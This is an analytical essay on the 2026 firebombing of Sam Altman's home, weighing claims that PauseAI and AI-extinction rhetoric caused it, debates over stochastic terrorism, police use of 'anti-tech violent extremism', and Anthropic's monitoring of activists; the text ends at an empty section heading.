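Tan calls Moreno-Gama "a 20-year-old PauseAI member". PauseAI replies that he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He attended no events, took part in no campaigns and received no support. Elmore says he "didn't get any further in onboarding", and that the server is separate from the channels where her American organisation does its work. Anyone can join the server, so Tan stretches membership of it into membership of the organisation. The figure of 34 comes from PauseAI. OPB and The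 Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) both repeat it but attribute it to the group, so they do not independently confirm it.

Tan also uses Moreno-Gama's "six community roles" to tie him to PauseAI. A Discord role is only a label, and on many servers users can pick some from a menu, so even if Tan's count is right, it doesn't show what Moreno-Gama did there. Tan's wording also gets stronger as the essay goes on. He first writes that Moreno-Gama "held" the roles, then that PauseAI "had given him" them, and by the section on money he calls them "credentialed community roles", though he offers no evidence of a credential. To show that the roles mattered, he would have to name them and say what a person holding them could do.

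The claim that PauseAI deleted the suspect's messages after the attack is partly true, as PauseAI admits. PauseAI says a moderator began removing them as part of the usual procedure for banning a user, but colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised investigators might want the messages. Tan doesn't mention that they stopped it, which makes careless routine moderation look like a cover-up. PauseAI doesn't say how many messages were deleted or whether it restored them. It could settle most of this by publishing the 34 messages, unless investigators object. At least one, from December 3, 2025, is already public: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

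That message could mean many things in a group that organises protests. PauseAI says that none of the 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence, and that moderators flagged one as ambiguous and issued a warning. Discord later banned Moreno-Gama for "off-platform behavior".

Tan makes a more damaging allegation in a single sentence, that moderators deleted another user's warning about violent rhetoric on the server instead of acting on it. If true, this bears directly on whether PauseAI could have foreseen trouble, and it would matter far more than any number of roles. Tan gives no date and does not say whose rhetoric it was. PauseAI's statement gives a general description of active moderation but does not address the alleged incident. The allegation is unproven, and PauseAI ought to answer it.

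Tan writes that an "AI Existential Risk Ecosystem" has directed over $1 billion to advocacy, and that the Future of Life Institute received one cryptocurrency donation worth more than $660 million. The $1 billion figure is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's map of donors, but the summary at the top of Tan's essay describes an ideology "backed by billions". The Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, so there is a real chain of payments, but it ends at PauseAI, and no one has shown a payment to Moreno-Gama. Tan doesn't say how much of the billion PauseAI received, which is what a reader would need to know first. He also says that donors "fund Discord servers", but Discord servers are free to open.

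Tan's choice of example further weakens the link to funding. To show what the billion dollars had bought, he quotes Stop AI's phrase about attempted murder. But Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the group, reports that Stop AI lacked the wealthy backers that support much of the field. When someone asked about its finances, the group replied with an obscenity and said it was poor. Tan then writes that "a 20-year-old read it" and decided that murder was self-defence, but he doesn't show that Moreno-Gama ever read it.

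Tan's case is stronger when he quotes the suspect. According to Tan, Moreno-Gama used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, after a fictional war against thinking machines. Four months before the attack, he recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In January 2026 he wrote online that extinction was "nearly certain" and added, "We must deal with the threat first and ask questions later." He also wrote a poem in which the children of AI developers die. Together with the document that police say they found on him, this is good evidence that he held this belief well before the attack and gave it as his reason. A critic who says that fear of extinction shaped his choice of target is very likely right.

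Tan claims much more. He says the attack was not a random act of madness but "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". He wrote this before the defence described acute psychosis in court, and no judge or jury has yet tested that description. Even if it is accurate, illness and ideology can work together, because a psychotic man's fears can still come from what he has read. But whether the attack was predictable depends on how often such reading leads to violence. A very large number of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and Tan cites one firebombing. His other two examples are Kirchner, who vanished, and the Indianapolis gunman, whose note was about data centres.

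The tweet that Tan cites from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor, cannot explain why Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco. Soares tweeted that Altman was "doing terrible stuff" on the same night that Moreno-Gama walked to Altman's house, but Moreno-Gama had already been in the city for days. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that he first checked into a hotel there on April 6. The tweet may still seem unkind, but Soares had no way of knowing what was about to happen.

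The hotel records also bear on Tan's claim, made in a heading, that "He Wasn't a Lone Wolf". In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for Moreno-Gama, and they thought she might be a co-conspirator. If she was, Tan's heading would be right, though for a reason he didn't know, and PauseAI's description of "a lone individual" would be wrong. But a phone call about checkout time is weak evidence of a plot, and it doesn't connect PauseAI to one.

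Tan also blames the New York Times, the columnist Ezra Klein and politicians who held hearings on extinction. He thinks they made a fringe idea respectable because frightening stories draw readers. Perhaps they did, but that would weaken his case against PauseAI. If Moreno-Gama could have picked up the idea from any newspaper, his 34 messages on a chat server explain very little about the attack.

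Near the end, Tan describes an "unspoken agreement" among safety advocates that the attacker's mistake was his timing, not his method. The advocates' public statements all contradict this, but an unspoken agreement is hard to disprove, much like the dozens of saboteurs Arnold imagined hiding inside the environmental movement. Tan's evidence is an answer Yudkowsky gave when a journalist asked why he wasn't attacking data centres himself. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't work, and Tan concluded that he had no moral objection.

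## The argument that belief in extinction leads to violence

Tan's reading of Yudkowsky's answer is an example of a wider charge that believing in extinction is dangerous even when the believers are peaceful. People who make this charge usually combine two arguments.

The implication argument is that anyone who believed AI will probably kill everyone would be justified in using violence to stop it, so advocates who say they believe this either support violence or don't mean what they say. The causation argument is that, whatever advocates intend, telling a great many people that everyone will die makes it likely that one of them will commit violence.

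When Sriram Krishnan called the attack on Altman's home "the logical outcome" of the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he may have meant that arson follows logically from the thesis. That would accuse them of holding a view that justifies arson, whether or not they admit it. Or he may have meant that some reader was bound to act on the book, which would fault them for publishing it even if they were sincere and peaceful.

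The two arguments need separate answers. Refuting the implication argument does not refute the causation argument, because a bad inference can still persuade an unstable reader. Likewise, proof that the book had moved someone to violence would not show that its authors secretly approved.

### The missing premises

Jordan Schachtel made the implication argument most fully in The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published after the attack. He asks "what moral framework permits you to only write strongly worded op-eds" if the threat is truly existential. He thinks most effective altruists and AI safety advocates are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, and he infers that "the larger the harm, the more extreme the justified response". On that reasoning, even a modest probability of extinction would justify almost anything once petitions had failed. He concludes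 that the movement has "no logical ceiling on justified action".

He is right that strict utilitarianism has no absolute prohibitions, and his worry about people who combine it with a belief that the stakes are enormous is reasonable. But he gives no evidence that most safety advocates are strict utilitarians. When PauseAI condemned the attack, it objected on principle, calling violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". Someone who thinks murder is wrong whatever its results can put the chance of extinction at 99% without contradiction, just as a pacifist can expect an invading army to win and still refuse to fight.

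The inference fails even for a strict utilitarian, who would judge an act by how much it changes the chance of a harm, multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 50%, and a firebombing would discredit the campaign for a treaty and so raise the chance to 50.1%. With about eight billion people alive, that increase means eight million more expected deaths. The higher the stakes, the worse that firebombing is. Zvi quotes Nate Soares making the same point, that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

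The argument therefore depends largely on whether violence would work. Yudkowsky's longest answer is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he wrote after the attack. He argues that many companies and researchers are looking for the same discoveries, so if one company closed, its staff would go to the others and Nvidia would sell the chips to someone else. Stopping 5% of the research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. A ban would have to hold in every country, and no vigilante can bring that about. He also argues that being more certain of the danger would not make violence work. He compares it to a parent who is sure that a child has terminal cancer and starts killing puppies, which would not cure the child however certain the parent was.

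Others stressed that violence would backfire. According to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger said terrorism would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent. Soares added that once people kill for a cause, leaders who support it feel like "cowards caving to terrorists".

These predictions about politics are probably correct, but Yudkowsky claims more than he needs to. An attack might conceivably slow one company for a while, but the case against it holds as long as the harm to the chances of passing a law outweighs the delay. Krueger is more careful. He cites research that found nonviolent movements more successful, but concedes that it mostly studied campaigns for independence or regime change, which differ from a campaign for regulation.

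### "Ineffective" and "wrong"

The pseudonymous accelerationist XLR8Harder objected that thinking violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. The objection is fair against any condemnation that relies on ineffectiveness alone. If the firebombing in the calculation above lowered the risk to 49.9% instead of raising it, the same arithmetic would be a reason to carry it out, and someone who had refrained from murder only because of the forecast might no longer hold back.

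Most of the condemnations objected to violence on moral grounds as well as for being ineffective. The head of the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation "of any kind" had no place in the debate. Zvi wrote of the attack, "It would be immoral even if it were effective." He explained that people spend so long on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees about the morality. There is also a practical reason to discuss effectiveness, since a person who has decided that ordinary morality no longer applies won't be stopped by hearing that murder is wrong, but he might be stopped by hearing that it would help the companies he hates.

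Yudkowsky holds that moral limits still apply when the stakes are high. When people asked whether he would approve of terrorism that worked, he said no and pointed to an old essay of his about ends and means. He argues there that people easily convince themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, especially when it also benefits them, so they should follow rules against such acts even when they think an exception is justified. This is roughly the ceiling that Schachtel says is missing. The rule forbids acting on the kind of calculation that worries Schachtel, although a philosopher could object that the rule itself rests on consequences.

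XLR8Harder's complaint contains some good advice. Readers may reasonably feel uneasy when a writer spends several pages explaining why terrorism would fail and leaves the moral objection until later or takes it for granted. Putting "it is wrong" in the first sentence has no downside, and Zvi did so.

### No acceptable answer

A moderate can rarely satisfy people who make the implication argument. Zvi reproduces many of their posts. An account called bone wrote that people who believe in extinction and are "unwilling to be violent" are cowards. Trey Goff told believers to "have the courage of your convictions". João Camargo replied to a mild post by the writer Andy Masley, "No one believes you actually think this," and added that assassinations would clearly be justified if Masley really believed it.

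Critics tell a moderate who calls violence wrong that she can't really believe in the danger. If she says violence wouldn't work, they say she would support it if it did. If she makes both points, some reply that she never promised to condemn effective violence, and others that she is only protecting her image. Zvi compares these critics to someone who asks, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and resents having had to ask.

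Schachtel, more politely, calls the disavowals sincere and commendable, but writes that they will "ring hollow" until the movement explains what it would do if democracy proved too slow. He also claims that no prominent figure has answered this, but Yudkowsky does in his essay. Yudkowsky argues that if the campaign for a law fails, attacking people still won't stop AI, so the only thing worth doing is to keep campaigning. His answer is direct but bleak, since he expects everyone to die if the campaign fails.

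If an accuser treats violence as proof of danger and peacefulness as proof of insincerity, nothing the moderates do can count in their favour. A better test of sincerity is what people give up for a belief, such as a career or a large share of their income. Many people in the field have given up one or the other.

The bind may also be dangerous. Ra, a user in Zvi's collection, wrote of preferring to look like "a potentially dangerous radical" than like a feckless and insincere grifter. If a frightened 20-year-old feels the same way, telling him that his patience proves his cowardice pushes him toward violence. Schachtel asks when working through democracy becomes "a moral abdication". If talk of extinction can lead readers to violence, as the causation argument claims, he should worry about who reads that question. Yudkowsky suspects that some of the taunters would welcome an attack because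 it would hurt his side. A few might, but most probably just want to win an argument.

### Stochastic terrorism

The strongest form of the causation argument is usually called "stochastic terrorism". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Popula's *Four Notes on Stochastic Terrorism* (2019) dates the term to around 2010, when it meant using mass communications to stir up lone attackers whose acts are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". On this definition, the speaker is the terrorist and the attacker is more like a weapon. Some later writers use the term more loosely for any public demonisation of a person or group.

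The idea is worth taking seriously because a tiny effect on each listener can add up across a large audience. Suppose a message reaches ten million people and gives each a one-in-ten-million chance of committing an attack they would not otherwise have committed. The chance that nobody attacks is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one attack is therefore about 63%, whatever the speaker intended, even though each listener is very unlikely to attack.

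Townhall compares stochastic terrorism to the decay of radioactive atoms, whose rate physicists have measured, but nobody has measured how many attacks follow from a million readings of a book about extinction. If one reading in ten billion led to an attack, the chance of an attack in the example would fall to about 0.1%. A proper estimate would also have to exclude people who would have attacked someone anyway, for another reason. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend of AI-related violence" up to that point, and a single firebombing is not enough to estimate a rate.

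Both sides of American politics now commonly make the accusation. The blog post *Stochastic terrorism* (2023) quotes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, who said that she received death threats whenever the broadcaster Tucker Carlson named her. She defined the practice as using a large platform to "target an individual until something happens". Townhall, a conservative site, applied the idea to the murder of the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk, while noting that the term has no exact legal meaning. In City Journal's *The Stochastic Terror Lie*, a guest on Carlson's programme objected to being linked in this way with the man who attacked Paul Pelosi, the husband of the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi. He wrote that there was no evidence the attacker had ever watched the programme.

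Scott Alexander objects that people on all sides have stretched the accusation until it serves mainly to discourage speech they dislike. He thinks people should be accurate about their opponents regardless, though he allows that a risk of violence may make accuracy more urgent. The pseudonymous writer Tenobrus, whom Zvi quotes, rejects the concept as unfalsifiable. Tenobrus objects equally to Ocasio-Cortez's use of it and to its use against people protesting over immigration raids or against safety advocates after the attack on Altman. When someone brought up "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", the words that supposedly sent four knights to kill Thomas Becket, Tenobrus answered that this was plain incitement, which is different.

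The evidence in the Altman case is stronger than City Journal's complaint suggests. Before the attack, the suspect had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book and written about extinction at length. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), which accepts that AI safety raises legitimate questions, adds the case of Sam Kirchner of Stop AI. According to The Atlantic, he had said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". The extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano defends the protest groups against blanket blame, but he told AFP in *'Existential risk': AI Panic Getting Out of Hand* (2026) that "lone wolf" was not an accurate term for such attackers, because they are embedded in a "digital ecosystem".

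But even if reading about extinction helped motivate these men, "terrorism" is the wrong word for what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. Ocasio-Cortez's definition requires a target, and the looser one requires demonisation. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a prediction that names nobody. A definition broad enough to include it would also include a doctor's warning about an epidemic. The two definitions fit much better when activists accuse particular developers of attempted murder, as Stop AI did.

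### Responsibility and influence

Wright distinguishes moral responsibility from causal influence, which offers a way to discuss causes without accusing anybody of terrorism. He thinks that holding speakers legally responsible for violence they never meant to encourage would threaten liberal democracy, but that knowing the effects of speech can help conscientious people adjust what they say. John Alioto made the same distinction in his debate with Shapira.

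Wright doesn't entirely separate the effects of speech from the speaker's responsibility. He adds that knowing the effects of speech can help people judge which lawful speech "deserves moral condemnation", and condemning speech for its effects means holding the speaker partly responsible for them. It would be more consistent to say that speakers are not to blame for the crime itself but can be to blame for carelessness if they could have made the same point with less risk. Marc Andreessen went much further. According to The AI Daily Brief, he said that people who preach an "apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Claiborne Hardware*, his legal claim is wrong unless those people incited, authorised or ratified the violence.

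Any account of what influences such violence should also consider every other plausible influence. Wright gives Yudkowsky's arguments no more weight than the impression that rich men have blocked regulation. The Verge mentions lost jobs and the psychological spirals that some people fall into after days of talking to a chatbot. The AI Daily Brief points to a wider tolerance of violence against executives. After a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, an Emerson poll found that 41% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought the killing at least somewhat acceptable, though most of them had presumably never read about misaligned superintelligence.

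Altman at first suspected that a long New Yorker investigation of his honesty had played a part in the attack. In a blog post afterward, he called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted using the word "incendiary". Zvi doubts that the article set off the attack. He guesses that the cause was anxiety about Anthropic's Mythos model, which was real news that had to be reported.

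### What friendlier critics want changed

Some of the people who argued that belief in extinction leads to violence take AI risk seriously or work on AI policy in good faith. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was "out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence. He compared its leaders' condemnations of violence to the disclaimer "this is not financial advice", which people use to protect themselves before giving financial advice. He also complained that these activists call people like him murderers and traitors, and thought that only they did this.

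Andreessen's manifesto also speaks of murder, and Zvi points out that prominent politicians in both parties use this sort of language constantly. Comparing disclaimers of violence to a financial pundit's disclaimers is also unfair to groups that ban members for violent talk, since pundits don't ban listeners who buy the shares. But Ball had been a target of such language himself, and his more interesting claim is that the danger comes from the certainty of the arguments. Someone who thinks disaster is 10% likely has reason to wait, gather evidence and persuade others, while someone who thinks it is certain and close may feel that he has nothing left to lose. The suspect in the Altman case had called extinction "nearly certain".

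Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticized activism by non-experts. He argued that experts now discuss the risks so widely that more amateur activism adds little and raises the chance of violence. The claim that it adds little is doubtful, since in April 2026 the United States still had almost no federal regulation of AI, and legislators respond to voters as well as to experts. Silencing amateurs also would not have kept the idea of extinction from the suspect, because the book he recommended was by two of the best-known specialists. Zvi lists a call to end "non-expert activism" among the attempts to use the attack for censorship.

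Zvi's own proposal is narrower and more useful because it concerns particular phrases. He wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", asking "what did you expect" after an attack, claiming that the labs "brought this on themselves", or describing violence as the "inevitable result" of not stopping them. He has no objection to plain forecasts, including personal estimates of the probability of doom, or to calling a model like Mythos a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks people who believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence should say so, as a claim about "cause and effect" rather than "moral blame".

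Zvi's standard would allow the book that Krishnan attacked but rule out much of what Stop AI published. It also permits near-certain forecasts, which Ball thinks are the real problem. Neither has evidence that could settle the disagreement, but Zvi's rule is easier to follow honestly. People can stop calling Altman a murderer without changing their view of the danger, but a writer who believes that doom is 95% likely can't report 40% without lying. Such a writer can still give the reasons for doubt and describe the lawful steps that might prevent the disaster.

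Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues more broadly in Tech Policy Press that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She cites the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to justify its brutality, and white supremacists who hope to speed up society's collapse. Unlike Krishnan, she applies the point to the AI industry. Her examples of apocalyptic language include statements by Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, an Anthropic post about humans losing control of AI, and Altman's remark to a Senate hearing that the technology could "go quite wrong". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* adds that such warnings were partly a sales tactic, and that the executives who issued them are "now telling everyone to calm down".

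A figure Abrams cites weakens her case somewhat. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of those more than a hundred million people have attacked anyone, so expecting an apocalypse can't be much of a warning sign by itself. The Islamic State's leaders also ordered their followers to kill, whereas the leaders of the AI safety movement beg theirs not to. Abrams describes LaSota, the Zizians' namesake, as having embraced violence to stop AI, but the known circumstances of the group's alleged killings point to rent, a possible inheritance and a traffic stop. Her advice to base the discussion on "facts and not fear" is hard to apply because people disagree about whether the facts justify fear.

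### Climate, abortion and war

Opponents of abortion have faced the same two arguments for decades. Many of them believe that abortion kills children. If the implication argument were sound, each of them would have to be a potential assassin or a liar, and the great majority are obviously neither. The causation argument is stronger here than in the AI case, because several attackers have murdered doctors and claimed to be saving the unborn. It is reasonable to conclude from these murders that campaigners shouldn't call a named doctor a murderer, but few people conclude that nobody may call abortion wrong. Masley draws this parallel and asks people to take similar care when describing particular figures in AI.

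Warnings about climate change have almost certainly contributed to some sabotage, but hardly anyone would ask climatologists to withhold their forecasts because of it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because responsibility for emissions is spread over billions of people, while a few well-known men run the leading AI companies. A person frightened of AI can therefore more easily find someone to hate, which is a good reason for AI safety advocates to be more careful than climate scientists about naming people.

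Yudkowsky draws a comparison with nuclear war. In the 1940s many people thought that every country would get nuclear weapons and eventually use them. Nobody expected these people to prove their sincerity by attacking the owners of uranium mines, which would not have stopped the weapons from spreading. Governments eventually slowed the spread with treaties and inspections, though some had believed that only a world dictatorship could do it. It would also have been odd to forbid the warning, because if the physicists had kept quiet for fear of provoking a madman, the public would have known less about a real danger.

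Applied evenly, the causation argument would also cover accelerationists' claims. The claim that delaying AI is a form of murder could lead an unstable reader with a dying parent to attack people who want a delay. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, reported around the time of the Altman attack that an investor had called for violence against him. Krishnan did not say which of his own side's claims people should stop making.

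He also did not discuss whether the book's thesis is true, and much of the disagreement depends on that. Yudkowsky and Soares's critics can weigh the chance of another firebombing against the warning's benefit to the public, but that benefit depends on how likely extinction is. For someone who puts the chance at one in a million, the warning has mostly downsides. Many of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey put it at 10% or higher, and at that level keeping quiet would be very hard to defend.

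## "Anti-tech violent extremism" in police and intelligence reports, 2026

By the spring of 2026, some police trying to work out who might throw the next firebomb were using the term "anti-tech violent extremism". Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* summarises a May 26 Wired article on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and "fusion centres", the regional hubs where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. These agencies were producing a growing number of reports that seemed to connect hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism.

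The best-known use of the phrase comes from analysts at the New York City police's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. They wrote that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years, and that big protests, particularly in major cities, could "devolve" into disorder and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes the category as one federal agencies use. Some may well use it internally, but Wired noted that the term appears in no public report on domestic extremism from Homeland Security or the FBI, so protesters have no federal definition to check.

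In that passage, the New York analysts attributed the disorder they expected to AI itself, not to people who warn about it, so they were not smearing anyone. A police force that expects upheaval should plan for angry crowds. But the word "devolve" is questionable because it implies that a large lawful protest is an early stage of terrorism.

Agencies grouped very different cases under the heading. The New York bureau highlighted the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, after whom the Zizians are named. She is a poor example of anti-technology violence, since nobody has charged her with any of the killings linked to the group. Several fusion centres tracked town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres planned for their neighbourhoods. After the shooting at a councilman's home in Indianapolis, a police chief might reasonably want an officer at the next vote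 on a data centre, but an officer can guard a meeting without anyone recording the residents' complaints as intelligence about extremism.

The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates "individuals who commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity" that breaks federal law or threatens national security. That standard is sound, but it doesn't explain why fusion centres, mostly run by state and local agencies, were interested in budget meetings.

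### The presidential memorandum

These reports are more worrying for lawful critics because of National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump signed in September 2025. It directs federal agencies to pursue "criminal and terroristic conspiracies", including the organisations and "funding sources" behind them. It also lists supposed "common threads" in political violence, among them anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender.

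Opposition to technology is not on that list. A zealous investigator might see an activist who says that AI companies are killing people for profit as anti-capitalist, but few of the researchers and policy groups who ask for safety tests would fit that description. Many of them have worked at those companies or taken money from their investors. The instruction about funding is more likely to affect them. When Trump signed the memorandum, he speculated that it might lead to prosecutions of two large Democratic donors, George Soros and Reid Hoffman. Hoffman sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the White House that autumn.

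Those details come from *Failure to Protect*, a July 2026 report that urges Congress to revoke the memorandum. It is published on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's website, but the Democratic minority's staff apparently wrote it, as it cites their correspondence with agencies and credits the senior Democrat, Gary Peters, with a law on terrorism reporting. Its subtitle accuses the Trump administration of having "gutted, politicized, and weaponized" counterterrorism, so it probably emphasises what makes the administration look bad, but it gives sources for most of its factual claims.

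As the Senate staff acknowledge, a president's memorandum can't give agencies powers that Congress hasn't granted, and no American law lets the government designate a domestic group as terrorist. Melinda Haas therefore slightly overstates the memorandum's role when she calls it "the legal engine" behind terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters, in an article on Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* page. But a president can use a memorandum to direct what agencies investigate. The FBI has set up a centre with staff from ten agencies to carry out this one, and is working with the tax authorities to investigate nonprofits for links to domestic terrorism.

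Fusion centres link the memorandum to the reports on AI. Leaked emails suggest that the FBI has briefed the national network of these centres on how to use its resources for NSPM-7, and some of the same centres were following complaints about data centres. A leaked draft of Homeland Security's threat assessment for 2026 introduces "class-based or economic grievances" as a possible motive for violence, without defining them. Fear of losing a job to AI is an economic grievance. None of this shows that the memorandum caused anyone to write about anti-tech extremism. The New York bureau answers to the city and had its own reasons to think about AI and unrest.

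The public can't easily find out how widely officials apply such categories. Congress has required the FBI and Homeland Security to report regularly on how they define domestic terrorism and how much of it they find. The latest report the Senate staff cite is from June 2023. The Biden administration never released the one due in 2024, and the second Trump administration has released none. Homeland Security also cancelled its contract for a University of Maryland database of terrorism and targeted violence. The university now funds the database itself but no longer records attackers' motives, so no one can use the database to check whether anti-technology violence is rising.

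### How researchers separate violent groups from reformers

Police can point to real incidents, including the firebomb at Sam Altman's home, the shooting in Indianapolis and the man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby. The lobby case shows how hard such incidents can be to classify. According to Ellis and colleagues, the man carried an envelope marked with the name of the executive he said was in danger, and told the guard he needed to warn someone. He may have been a threat, a confused man or someone who sincerely believed he was helping. A guard has to treat all three as dangerous at first, but an analyst who later counts anti-tech incidents should distinguish between them.

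Jordyn Abrams argues for taking the danger of anti-tech violence seriously in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research group. She says that anger about technology often comes from "legitimate grievances", but that such grievances have led to violence before. She also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and approval of political violence among American adults.

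That finding deserves attention, but police can't use it to pick out suspects. The association doesn't show that the fear caused the support for violence, since something else, such as distrust of institutions, could cause both. Most people who tell a pollster that political violence can be justified will never commit any.

Abrams distinguishes two kinds of violent anti-technology extremism. Some extremists aim only to destroy technology, whether that means industrial society or one invention such as AI. Others already belong to a violent movement and use hostility to technology to recruit people or choose targets. She worries that anti-technology posts on social media could lead people towards either kind.

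Her second kind draws on the work of Mauro Lubrano, an extremism researcher at Bath, who found anti-technology ideas in three violent milieus: insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. The three groups want different societies, but they all see technology, much as Theodore Kaczynski did, as a single "mega-machine" whose parts depend on one another. If that were true, regulating one part would be pointless and only destroying the whole would help.

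People who want AI tested before release think that engineers can make a dangerous technology safer and that governments can require them to. PauseAI makes a much more drastic demand, that governments agree to stop one kind of AI development, but it does not oppose technology in general. A police analyst could therefore learn a lot by asking whether any law would satisfy a particular person or group. A treaty could satisfy PauseAI, but not an eco-extremist who wants to bring down industrial society.

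Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man charged with the attack on Altman's home, shows the limits of that question. He wrote about human extinction, and no public evidence places him among anarchists, eco-extremists or eco-fascists. A strict law on AI might have satisfied him. Many peaceful people share his fear of extinction, but unlike them, he was allegedly willing to kill. Aims can help police understand a group, but only conduct, such as threats, weapons or plans, can justify treating someone as violent.

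Lubrano and Abrams have both made points that weigh against using their work to discredit reformers. After the April attack, Lubrano warned against conflating groups that want regulation with groups that want destruction, and Abrams says the AI industry's own language contributes to extremism. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports other experts' concern that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. If they are right, companies that tell workers AI will inevitably take their jobs may do more harm than campaigners who ask workers to write to their senators.

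### Whom a broad category catches

The civil liberties objection is that "anti-tech" describes an opinion that many respectable people hold. In the week of the Wired article, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical calling for AI to be "disarmed". A month earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that New York State had proposed a three-year moratorium on permits for new data centres. The residents at those town halls were asking for roughly what some state politicians were already proposing.

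The fusion centres' interest in budget meetings suggests that some agencies did not limit the category to violence, which weakens the defence that its full name includes the word "violent". The FBI's earlier treatment of environmentalists is also a reason for caution, because some nonviolent protesters ended up on a watchlist. Lawful campaigners can suffer in this way without any official publicly accusing them, and they may never find out.

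Overbroad monitoring could also make violence more likely. People who expect the police to record their names may stop going to meetings, which are one of the few places where an angry person can object to a data centre and sometimes win. Nobody has measured how many people peaceful organising keeps from violence, but police take a risk when they scare people away from it.

Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who worked on the Wired story, has a darker explanation. According to *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’* (Hedges, 2026), an introduction to an interview with him, the security agencies that grew up after September 11 need new threat categories to sustain themselves. Agencies do have an interest in finding new threats, because threats bring budgets. But the firebomb and the shooting in Indianapolis were real, and analysts would have needed some name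 for them even if their budgets were secure.

### Anthropic's security team

Companies watch activists as well. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor opponents of rapid AI development. Other outlets, including Cybernews, repeated the story the next day. In the Cybernews article, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, Krištopaitytė (2026) added that the company lists activism as a "global threat".

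That charge rests on a job advertisement from August. Anthropic offered $180,000 to $230,000 for an intelligence specialist to investigate global threats including "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and foreign governments' targeting of the AI sector. The wording is bad because activism is lawful, and a company that meant violent activism or attempts to break into its offices could have said so.

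Boguslaw's other main source is a podcast interview from 2025, so at least some of the monitoring began before the attack on Altman's home. In the interview, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said that a contractor, Samdesk, had warned the company that protesters had moved their demonstration forward. With about an hour's notice, the security team sent a visiting executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. This is fairly ordinary protection. The team used the time and place of a public protest to avoid it, and Ellison doesn't mention identifying anyone who took part.

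Boguslaw also calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", which is his own term. In the interview, an Anthropic security manager spoke of moving towards "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management", which could describe almost any bodyguard's job. How worrying the approach is depends on what the company treats as a sign of danger.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. The closest it has come to an answer was in July, when it told The Wall Street Journal that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to follow "concerning behavior over time". It said this helped it notice early when someone's behaviour was escalating. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to police. This suggests that the tracking sometimes picks out the right people,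 but working out how often it picks out the wrong ones would require the total number tracked. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by explaining whether a person must make a threat to be tracked, or whether joining a protest is enough.

In one known case, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the police but, citing its policy, refused to give them the messages. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* adds that police did not arrest the man, who later said he had been joking. Few people would blame a company for reporting such a message, but the police had to judge a threat they couldn't read. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic because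 it could be liable if it stayed silent and someone died. He also thought that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people the police should leave alone.

Anthropic follows protests near its staff and keeps track of people it considers dangerous. The headlines claimed more than the evidence supports. Nobody has shown that the company keeps files on peaceful campaigners because of their views, or that it has used what it collects to discredit them, though the advertisement gives campaigners a fair reason to ask whether it does.

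### The category and the moderates

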